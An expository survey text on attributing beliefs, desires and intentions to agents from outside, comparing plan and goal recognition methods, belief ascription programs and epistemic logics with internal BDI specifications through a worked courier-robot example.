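In one example, an observer has four traces of an animal that sometimes sees food and sometimes has a screen in its way. The animal eats in three. In the other, the only one in which it has never seen food disappear, it doesn't eat, although food is in plain view for the last three moments. If the absence of a screen counts as the opportunity, "food is visible now, and the animal has seen food disappear before" meets both conditions for an intention to eat.

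The statement "the animal saw food near the start" also passes, because the animal saw food at one of the first two moments in each of the three traces where it eats. To tell the two statements apart, the observer would need a trace in which food is visible from the start and never disappears.

The desire that Jonker and colleagues attribute to the animal does not meet their own conditions. The animal has this desire when it sees no food but has seen some earlier, and the additional reason is that food is present. The necessity condition requires a moment when the animal has the desire and also believes that food is present, but the animal has the desire only when it can see that there is none.

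The conditions for intention also do not allow for a change of plan. The student who intends to climb the dormitory wall believes that she has the opportunity, but she never climbs because somebody opens the door. The sufficiency condition then implies that she never had the intention. Adding "the door is locked" to the opportunity does not help, since she believed that too when she made her plan. The conditions are also too weak, because a statement that becomes true only at the moment of action can satisfy them. Such an intention could not guide planning as Bratman's intentions do.

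### A manager and an employee

Jonker and colleagues apply the method to an employee who is usually cooperative but sometimes tries to avoid a task. His manager has noticed when he does this and attributes a desire and an intention to him.

| | When it occurs | How the manager can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to avoid the task | He receives the request, sees that the task is urgent, and has not heard before that it might come up | Warn him in advance |
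| Intention to avoid it | He has the desire, and believes that colleagues are able to do the task and have time for it | Tell him that only he has the expertise |
| Rejecting the task | He has the intention, and believes that his own agenda is full | Move one of his other tasks to a colleague |

Suppose the manager asks him on Friday afternoon for a report by the end of the day. He has heard nothing about it before, he believes that two capable colleagues are free, and his agenda is full. All the conditions in the table hold, so she can predict that he will refuse. If she had mentioned on Thursday that the report might be needed, he would not have had the desire, and by the necessity conditions he would have had neither the intention nor a reason to refuse. She can work this out knowing only what he has seen and heard.

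The manager can use the records to test whether he rejects tasks in exactly these circumstances, but not to test how she divides those circumstances between desire, reason and opportunity. She could count his colleagues' free time as part of the opportunity instead of the reason for the intention. She would then predict the same refusals, but would say that he intends to avoid some tasks even when he believes nobody else has time for them.

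Jonker and colleagues do not claim that these patterns are causal, but the manager's remedies work only if the patterns still hold when she intervenes. If people had previously warned him only about easy tasks, for example, he might still reject a difficult one after a warning.

Their simple definition of belief does not cover another of their examples. An employee expects his manager to ignore a finished solution to a problem, but to support it if a few hints lead her to believe that she helped find it. Nobody tells her that she helped, so under the definition she cannot believe that she did.

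### Equal histories and inner states

Jonker and colleagues assume that two copies of the same agent with exactly the same history of inputs are in the same inner state, which they consider reasonable for software on a deterministic machine. Most of their definitions do not strictly require this assumption, but without it the search for suitable past statements would probably fail. Suppose a robot uses a random number to choose between the left and right corridors. Two copies may have identical inputs and go different ways, so no statement about their inputs can be both sufficient and necessary for going left. An observer could count the random number as an input, but would then need a record of it.

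An observer's records of people are rarely complete. Two employees may have seen and heard the same things since their manager started taking notes, but still react differently because of earlier experiences. The employees also differ as people, so a pattern that fits one may not fit the other.

The assumption allows the agent to forget its history. Suppose a robot can store only one fact. It sees that the door is open, then replaces this fact with the fact that the lift works. Under the definition, the robot still believes the door is open, although nothing in its memory could make it act on that belief. An analyst who started from the robot's local state would conclude that it no longer knew anything about the door.

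If an agent does have inner states of belief, desire and intention, the same criteria can be used to test those states. An inner state represents the belief that p if it is present at exactly the times t when Belief(p, t) is true. The entry "take_lift" on a delivery robot's stack represents an intention if it meets the sufficiency and necessity conditions, with a working lift as the opportunity.

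This helps with the grounding problem, because a designer can check whether a data structure named "intentions" is correctly connected to what the robot perceives and does. But the test is reliable only if the definitions are right. The robot that can store only one fact fails it, as it should if beliefs are meant to last. A better robot, which infers that the ramp is wet, also fails, because it stores a belief that it never received as information.

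The observer must also know which events are the agent's inputs and actions, an assumption Jonker and colleagues call severe. Finding a suitable past statement may require searching many histories, much as in machine learning, but checking one against a new history is quick. Jonker and colleagues report an agent architecture that identifies another agent's attitudes in this way.

### Recognising a plan from some of its steps

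Plan recognition needs fewer records of the agent but more knowledge of what actions are for. The observer sees part of a single course of action and infers the rest. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, treats this inference as a problem of logic. He concentrates on "keyhole" recognition, in which the agent is not trying to make its intentions clear, and assumes that the agent's plans contain no errors.

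The observer has a library of plans and their steps. In Kautz's first example it contains four activities:

| Activity | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunting | Get a gun; go to the woods |
| Robbing a bank | Get a gun; go to a bank |
| Cashing a cheque | Go to a bank |

Suppose the observer sees a man get a gun. The library implies that hunters get guns, but not that anyone who gets a gun is going hunting. To draw a conclusion, she has to assume that the library is complete, meaning that every step belongs to some activity in it. It then follows that the man is going to hunt or rob a bank.

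If the man next goes to a bank, he may be robbing it, or he may be cashing a cheque on his way to hunt. Kautz adds the assumption that people are engaged in as few separate activities as the observations allow, so the observer concludes that the man is robbing the bank. If she knows that he isn't robbing it, the assumption allows two activities, and she concludes that he is going hunting and cashing a cheque.

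Kautz also assumes that the library lists every way of doing something, and that two kinds of activity never overlap unless the library lists them as overlapping. For example, an observer sees a cook making noodles and knows that there will be no Alfredo sauce. In Kautz's small cookbook, the remaining pasta dishes are spaghetti with marinara sauce and spaghetti with pesto, so the observer can already predict that the cook will make spaghetti and boil it. When the cook starts a marinara sauce, which could also go with chicken, the observer assumes that the cook is carrying out a single activity and concludes that the dish is spaghetti marinara.

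This method gives definite conclusions and shows which assumption each one depends on. But it doesn't account for how common the activities are, so it infers one bank robbery rather than two ordinary errands. Kautz acknowledges that a probabilistic theory can do better here. *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026) still list the bias towards few goals and the lack of probabilities as limitations of his early work with James Allen. In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Goldman, Geib and Miller responded with a probabilistic theory based on how agents carry out their plans.

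The library also prevents an observer from recognising a plan that the agent has just invented or one that rests on a mistake. Konolige and Pollack (1989), in *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, treat plan recognition as attributing beliefs and intentions, which the observer may later have to withdraw. Their system weighs arguments for competing attributions and does not assume that the observer thinks the agent's plan would work. If Ann walks towards a chemist's that the observer knows has closed down, the observer can still conclude that she intends to buy medicine there.

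### Comparing costs with and without the observed actions

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replace the library with a description of the possible actions, their effects and their costs. The observer also needs a list of possible goals and the probability of each before any observation. For every goal G, an ordinary planning program then calculates two costs:

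- c₁ is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions in the observed order.
- c₂ is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not.

If c₁ is lower than c₂, the observed actions are what one would expect from an agent with that goal. The probability of observing O, given the goal G, is:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(c₁ − c₂)))

The positive number β represents how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies P(O | G) by the prior probability of G, then rescales the results so they add to 1.

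Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction. It may be going to office A or office B, which were equally likely before the turn, and β is 1.

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the left turn | Cheapest plan without it | Difference | P(left turn, given goal) | P(goal, given left turn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Office B | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The turn saves 2 units on the way to A and adds 2 on the way to B, so A has a probability of about 0.88. If B had been nine times as likely as A beforehand, the probability of A would be about 0.45. The result also depends on β being positive, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If β were −1, the robot would prefer inefficient plans, and the same turn would give A a probability of 0.12.

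In an earlier version of their method, Ramírez and Geffner accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it included the observed actions, so one detour could rule out every goal. In their new example, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals by a route that is not the shortest to any of them. The earlier method rejects all six, while the new one gradually shifts its estimate towards the agent's actual goal.

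The new method also uses the fact that some goals predict an action better than others. Suppose an agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. One possible goal is straight above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. A shortest route to any of the three can start with a move up. But only the middle goal requires that first move, because a shortest route to either side goal could also start sideways. The middle goal is therefore the most likely.

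Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, the observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and must work out which of 20 words the blocks will spell. With a tenth of the actions visible, a planner that always finds an optimal plan ranked the right word first every time, but on average six words tied for first place. With half of the actions visible, about two words tied. This planner took around 20 minutes or more per problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but with half of the actions visible it ranked the right word first, or tied for first, only 54% of the time.

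These results are somewhat biased in the method's favour, because the observed actions in this and three other kinds of problem came from an optimal plan. Seeing every observable action does not always settle the goal. In a kitchen problem with three possible meals, it still left an average of about 1.5 meals tied for first place.

The formula also depends only on the optimal plan of each kind, not on how many such plans there are. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half, although one quarter would be more accurate.

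A more serious limitation for attributing attitudes is that the agent and the observer must have the same complete information about the starting situation. If the observer knows that the chemist's has closed down, her planner will treat Ann's walk there as a detour, and so as evidence against the goal of buying medicine. To interpret the walk correctly, the observer must already know what Ann believes.

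### Starting from one's own beliefs

People often attribute beliefs to others with little evidence. Wilks and Bien (1983), in *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, propose a rule: assume that another person's view of something is the same as your own unless you have explicit evidence to the contrary. Ballim, Wilks and Barnden (1991), in *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification*, describe ViewGen, a program based on this rule.

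ViewGen stores its own beliefs as explicit sentences grouped by topic, along with any beliefs of other people that differ from its own. To build another person's view of a topic, it copies its own beliefs about that topic into a new group and leaves out those that conflict with its information about the person. In one example, ViewGen acts as a medical adviser to a patient called John. Its stored beliefs are that John is six feet tall, that he is not healthy, and that he thinks he is healthy. In its version of John's view, John is six feet tall and healthy.

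This default attributes beliefs that a trace would miss. Under Jonker and colleagues' definition, John believes that he has two hands only if the record shows that he once received this information, whereas ViewGen attributes the belief to him without such a record. However, the simple rule also attributes beliefs about things John has had no chance to learn. If the program has just read his X-ray and he has not seen it, the rule still gives him the program's belief about the result, unless something in the program's data blocks the attribution.

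### Beliefs about beliefs

ViewGen can apply the rule repeatedly to work out what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Suppose it believes that the Earth is round and that John thinks it is flat, and it has no special information about Mary. By default, it assumes that Mary thinks the Earth is round. But to work out what John thinks Mary believes, it starts from John's view and concludes that he thinks she believes the Earth is flat.

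Wilks and Bien show why a program needs to keep such viewpoints apart. In their example, a user tells a program that Frank is coming tomorrow. The program considers what the user thinks Frank thinks of it, takes the remark as a warning, and offers to leave. When the user asks whether Frank really dislikes it, the program considers Frank's view directly, finds no information, and replies that it does not know. Speakers also use beliefs they do not share. Someone at a party may ask about "the lady drinking the martini" although he knows her glass contains water, because he expects his listener to think it is a martini.

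ViewGen builds these viewpoints on demand instead of storing them all in advance. Ballim and colleagues ask their readers whether they already know what Gorbachev believes the US President believes about Gaddafi. Most people could work out an answer, but they probably didn't have one ready. Building viewpoints on demand also avoids the endless series of beliefs about beliefs that common knowledge would require.

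Lee and Wilks, in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, argue that ordinary conversation does not need the whole series of nested beliefs. Lee's earlier study of recorded dialogues found no exchange that required more than two levels of belief about belief. When speakers wrongly assumed that they shared some information, they quickly corrected the mistake. This is consistent with Halpern and Moses's result about the two generals, because the generals insist on certainty before they attack, while people in conversation can usually correct a mistake and try again.

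Lee and Wilks extend ViewGen to goals and intentions, but do not apply the default rule to them. A doctor who believes that the patient is ill can often assume that a colleague believes it too, but not that the colleague shares her intention to catch the six o'clock train. Goals and intentions change more quickly than beliefs, since people drop them once they have achieved them, and they often depend on a person's role. The program therefore uses stereotypes, which for doctors include the goals of diagnosing and curing patients. To interpret an action, it collects the goals it could attribute to the agent and looks for a plan that includes the action and achieves at least one of them. It builds this plan from the beliefs it attributes to the agent, which may be false, so unlike Ramírez and Geffner's method it can explain Ann's walk to the closed chemist's.

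### How far such attributions can be trusted

Both the default rule and the stereotypes treat an attribution as settled until contrary evidence appears. Jameson (1995), in *Logic Is Not Enough*, argues that logical approaches do not adequately handle uncertainty about what other people know. He proposes estimating what they know with probabilities, a method that a system can combine with a logic for reasoning about beliefs. A program could then treat it as almost certain that John knows his own height, but doubtful that he knows a medical term.

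An observer may also be wrong about how another agent reasons. Ballim and colleagues argue that no finite number of observations could prove that someone uses even a simple rule such as modus ponens, so ViewGen has to assume this by default as well. Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, study agents that attribute both beliefs and inference rules to one another. They prove that agents with limited memory and computing power are not guaranteed to make correct attributions, even in the limit, and propose a solution for agents with feasible resources.

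Even correct attributions differ in how useful they are. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states "theory of mind". In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of research on this ability and AI, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) present it as essential for predicting behaviour. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) investigate which of an agent's many possible beliefs people choose to mention. They hypothesise that people prefer beliefs that explain what the agent does, and they consider how accurate and informative a belief is and whether it helped to cause the action. If Ann takes an umbrella, for example, an observer is more likely to say that she thinks it will rain than that she thinks umbrellas have handles. ViewGen's default rule could attribute both beliefs to her, but it does not identify which one explains her action.

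## One agent described both ways: the design trade-offs

A courier robot leaves the depot at 9:00 with a parcel for room A. At 9:02 it finds the door in the main corridor shut and turns into a side corridor that also leads to room A. At 9:04 the dispatcher radios that the order has been cancelled, and the robot takes the parcel back to the depot. A designer could have described this robot in a BDI logic before it ran, while an observer can attribute attitudes to it from a log of what it did that morning.

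### What the designer can derive

Let p be "the parcel is in room A" and q be "the order stands". The designer gives the robot, r, a persistent goal that depends on the order, (P-R-GOAL r p q). The table traces the three beliefs that would each allow the robot to drop the goal.

| Time | What the robot learns | Believes p? | Believes p will never be true? | Believes q is false? | Status of the goal |
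|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | There is a parcel for room A | no | no | no | Must keep it |
| 9:02 | The main door is shut | no | no, because it knows of the side corridor | no | Must keep it |
| 9:04 | The order is off | no | no | yes | May drop it |

The designer can also derive the detour. At 9:02 the robot comes to believe that the parcel will reach room A only if it takes the side corridor. By Cohen and Levesque's realism condition, taking the side corridor is then one of its goals too. (By the same argument, so is using the extra battery power that the detour costs.)

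The cancellation is harder, because the definition permits the robot to drop the goal without requiring it to. A robot that carried on to room A would still satisfy the formula. To derive that it stops, the designer has to add a rule such as (BEL r ¬q) → ¬(GOAL r (LATER p)). That rule only removes the robot's reason to go forward. To derive that it turns back, the designer also has to give it the goal of returning undelivered parcels to the depot. Under Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment strategy, the robot would have to keep its intention after the message, since it could still reach room A.

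### What the observer can infer

Room A also contains a battery charger. Suppose an observer who doesn't know how the robot works considers two goals, delivering the parcel and reaching the charger, and compares the costs of plans, as in Ramírez and Geffner's method of goal recognition. For either goal, waiting for someone to open the main door has a cost six units higher than the detour. The detour is therefore equally probable under both goals, and her estimate at 9:03 is the same as before the robot set out.

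The robot's response to the cancellation helps her tell the two goals apart. Suppose she thinks a robot making a delivery would turn back after such a message 95% of the time, and a robot looking for a charger only 5% of the time. If she considered the goals equally likely before the robot turned back, the probability of delivery is now 0.95. If she thought the charger was three times as likely as delivery, because the battery is usually low at that hour, the probability is about 0.86.

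She could have told them apart earlier by switching on a charger nearer the depot and watching whether the robot changed course. But neither test rules out every rival explanation. A robot whose only goal is to obey the dispatcher's latest message would also have set out, taken the detour and turned back. To test this, she could ask the recipient to meet the robot and carry the parcel into room A himself. A robot that wants the parcel to be in room A can stop once it learns the parcel is there, while one merely obeying the message will keep going.

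### Who is making the model

Suppose the dispatcher cancelled the order at 9:03, a minute before the message arrived. During that minute the robot falsely believed that the order stood. How someone models this minute depends on who they are, as Aucher (2010), in *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic*, explains. He distinguishes three points of view:

- In the *internal* approach, the modeller is one of the agents in the situation, and may be wrong about it.
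- In the *perfect external* approach, she is outside the situation and knows everything about it, including what each agent believes.
- In the *imperfect external* approach, she is outside it but may be uncertain or mistaken.

In Aucher's example, Alice secretly looks at a coin in a closed box, and Yann suspects nothing. Alice knows which side is up in an all-knowing outsider's model, but not in Yann's own model. The courier case has the same structure. Here is a perfect external model of it just after 9:03, assuming that the dispatcher knows his message has not arrived.

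| World | The order | Worlds the robot considers possible | Worlds the dispatcher considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | is off | w1 | w0 |
| w1 | stands | w1 | w1 |

To obtain an agent's own model from this one, Aucher starts with the worlds the agent considers possible in the actual world and adds any others reachable from them through some agent's beliefs. For the dispatcher, this gives the whole table, because he has understood the situation correctly. For the robot, it gives only w1. Nobody could rebuild the full model from the robot's model alone, because the robot's model contains no world in which the order is off. An analyst who had both agents' models and knew the actual facts could rebuild it.

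The two viewpoints also have different logics. From outside, the robot's beliefs satisfy KD45 and may be false. From the robot's own point of view, whatever it believes is true, so Aucher's internal logic adds the axiom B_Y φ → φ for the modeller Y, here the robot. Other agents need not accept that Y is always right, so Y cannot infer in this logic that they do. A formula φ is valid in the internal logic exactly when "Y believes φ" is valid in the external one. For example, an outsider can truthfully say "the order is off and the robot does not believe it", but the robot could never accept this about itself.

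Aucher's "internal" therefore means something different from internal description. A BDI logic posits attitudes in the robot, but the modeler stands outside and knows all the facts, so Aucher classes the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, along with KARO, as perfect external. Aucher finds this at odds with the aim of implementing them in machines. The criticism is fair if the robot itself has to reason about what the dispatcher believes. It is weaker when a designer uses the logic as a specification, because she can say from outside what the robot should believe and do. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) makes the same distinction in automated planning, where the external perspective is that of a system designer who knows the initial state and the effect of every action.

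The observer with the log takes the imperfect external view. Aucher represents such an observer's uncertainty by a finite set of perfect external models. His models contain only beliefs, but if we add goals, she has one model in which the robot is making a delivery and another in which it is looking for a charger. After 9:04 she can more or less discard the second.

### The same behaviour from a lookup table

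An enormous table could replace the robot's program. Each row would list a possible history of inputs and the action to take next. The row for "parcel for room A, main door shut, order off" would contain "turn round". The new robot would behave exactly as the old one would, whatever inputs it received.

The philosopher Ned Block made this kind of machine famous in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine finds the conversations that begin with what the two parties have typed so far, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces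 it. He extends the argument to robots. If an agent's senses can register only finitely many different signals, it can receive only finitely many sequences of them in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all.

They could not do so in practice. A courier that reads four yes-or-no sensors once a second has more than 10⁷² possible input histories in one minute. The argument requires only that the table be possible in principle.

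The replacement does not affect attributions based only on inputs and outputs. Under Jonker and colleagues' definition, for example, the robot still believes at 9:03 that the main door is shut, because it has seen the door and received no later information. Brafman and Tennenholtz allow for such cases, accepting that what they describe as a change of belief may really be "some complex assembler routine".

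A claim about stored intentions, however, becomes false, because the table has no entry for the delivery. The original robot had one, which made it look for another route at 9:02 and which it deleted at 9:04. The missing entry refutes the formula (P-R-GOAL r p q) only if a theorist has solved the grounding problem by defining goals as entries in the robot's memory. Otherwise, she could stipulate the same accessibility relations for the new robot as for the old one, and the formula would still hold.

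Knowledge defined by local states is a less obvious case. The new robot has to keep its whole history of inputs to find the right row, while the old program may have discarded some of it. If the old robot forgot the colour of the main door after passing it, the new robot still knows the colour, although this doesn't change what either robot does.

Block's conclusion concerns intelligence, and applying it to intentions takes a further step. That step is easy for stored intentions, which are defined by what the machine contains. It is more controversial to say that the new robot does not *really* intend to deliver the parcel, and Dennett would probably reject the question. Block imagines Martians whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. In the same way, a robot might store an intention in some form quite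 unlike a stack of plans. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. That would not help an observer of the courier, because the two robots are assumed to behave alike in every situation she could arrange.

### The two approaches compared

| | Internal BDI description | External ascription |
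|---|---|---|
| Information required | The attitudes the designer wants; for an existing robot, also a link between them and its code | The system's possible states, a log of inputs and outputs, or its choices together with assumptions about its utilities |
| Uniqueness | The designer fixes one description, but a program alone usually fits many | Several attributions usually fit; background assumptions and further tests reduce the number |
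| False belief and error | The logic can express false beliefs, and a robot that breaks an axiom counts as faulty | Local states alone give only true beliefs; a strange action may be a mistake or a sign of another goal |
| Intention and desire | Separate operators or definitions | Hard to separate from choices alone |
| Idealised reasoning | In most of the logics, the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs | The observer often assumes good reasoning and good choices |
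| Cost of computation | Checking a listed model is fast for its size; deciding what follows from a specification may be very slow | Finding an attribution may take a long search; applying it to new cases is often quick |
| Design | Specifies when the robot should keep or drop a goal | Can specify what a robot must know before it acts, but usually describes a system that already exists |
| Verification | Applies to the code only once somebody has grounded the attitudes | Can check claims about knowledge against a model of the system's possible runs |
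| Prediction | Works if the robot meets the specification | Works without the code, mostly in situations like those observed |
| Explanation | Can name the state that led to an action, if the robot has such a state | Shows which goal and beliefs would make sense of the action |

An observer can use criteria to choose among the attributions that fit an agent's behaviour. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) proposes two such criteria and gives conditions under which they leave only one attribution. Having a single attribution is useful for prediction, but the criteria may have excluded others that fit the behaviour equally well.

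Suppose the robot had carried on to room A after 9:04. The robot is faulty if the designer's formulas are a specification, but the formulas are wrong if they are a theory of how an existing robot works. The observer has to decide whether the robot wanted the charger, never received the message, or received it and malfunctioned. She could find out whether the message arrived by reading a log of the robot's inputs, but not by watching a video of its movements.

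Suppose instead that the dispatcher says at 9:04 that all orders from before 8:30 are cancelled, and the robot has stored the time of this order as 8:15. If its beliefs obey KD45, which idealises reasoning, it immediately believes that its own order is cancelled. But a program with no rule for comparing times will carry on to room A. An observer who starts by assuming that the robot is perfectly rational, the practice that Jago criticises, would take this as evidence that it wanted the charger. Jonker and colleagues' simple definition has the opposite weakness, since even a program that could compare the times would not count as believing that its order was cancelled.

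Aucher thinks logical omniscience is a real problem when we model people, but not when we design artificial agents. His internal logic is decidable, so a machine that uses it can eventually work out any consequence. But deciding validity is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it may take too long for a robot that has to choose a corridor.

The difficulty of model checking also depends on how compactly the model is written. Checking is fast relative to the model's size only if the whole model is written out. *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019) gives a compact version that starts from agents' stored beliefs, and shows that checking then becomes PSPACE-hard. A shorter description may therefore require much more computation to check.

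Intention is the hardest attitude to identify from outside. Suppose a courier robot stores no plan and recalculates its best destination every second. It wants both to deliver a parcel and to charge its battery, and delivery comes out slightly ahead each time. Its log could be the same as that of a robot that chose delivery at nine o'clock and did not reconsider. An observer might try to distinguish them by offering a slightly better errand halfway along the corridor, expecting only the robot without a plan to accept. But that robot may also refuse if it takes into account the time and energy needed to change direction. In a BDI logic, the designer can state that the first robot has two desires and no lasting intention, but she then has to make sure that this is true of the machine.

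### The case for each approach, and for combining them

The best argument for internal description is that it let the designer work out what the robot should do about a cancellation before one occurred. She could also see that the persistent goal alone did not determine the response, and add the missing rule. An observer could have learned nothing about how the robot should handle a cancellation from a log of a thousand successful deliveries. Bratman's argument from limited time is another reason to build intentions into the robot.

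External ascription is most useful when someone has to deal with a machine she did not build. A building manager may use courier robots from three manufacturers, one with a BDI interpreter, one with a language model and one with no recognisable plans. She can apply the same tests to all of them, and her predictions can still hold after a software update that rewrites the program but keeps the behaviour.

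The two approaches can also be combined. An observer can suppose that the robot has a particular BDI structure, work out how such a robot would behave, and then look for the structure inside it. With the courier robot, she might suppose that an entry in memory represents the intention to deliver and depends on the order. She would then predict that the entry remains when a door is shut but disappears when the order is cancelled, and check the robot's memory in both cases.

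Jonker and colleagues' criteria for whether an inner state is present at the right times can serve as such a test. They don't allow for a change of plan, so the observer has to add the condition "unless a cancellation arrives first".

Timing alone is still not enough, because the lookup table can pass the test. The robot's position in the table is an internal state, and the observer can list all the rows in which the old robot would have had the intention. The property "the robot is at one of these rows" is then true at exactly the right times. Jonker and colleagues' definition allows such a property because it lets simpler internal state properties be combined with "or".

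Intervening on the robot's memory gives a better test. If the observer deletes the delivery entry at 9:03 without sending any message, the original robot should stop heading for room A. The lookup table has no single entry to delete, since changing one row affects only what the robot does after one history of inputs. The test also catches the opposite case, a robot that keeps a list of intentions for its display screen but steers by some other part of the program. The list has the right name and changes at the right times, but deleting an item doesn't change where the robot goes.

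This method requires access to the robot's memory and a good guess about where to look. If the guess is wrong, the observer may miss an intention that the robot stores in another form. Deleting the entry can also mislead her, since a robot that stops in the corridor may have lost its intention or may have crashed. She would learn more by changing "room A" to "room C" in the entry and seeing whether the robot takes the parcel to room C, which a crash would be unlikely to make it do.
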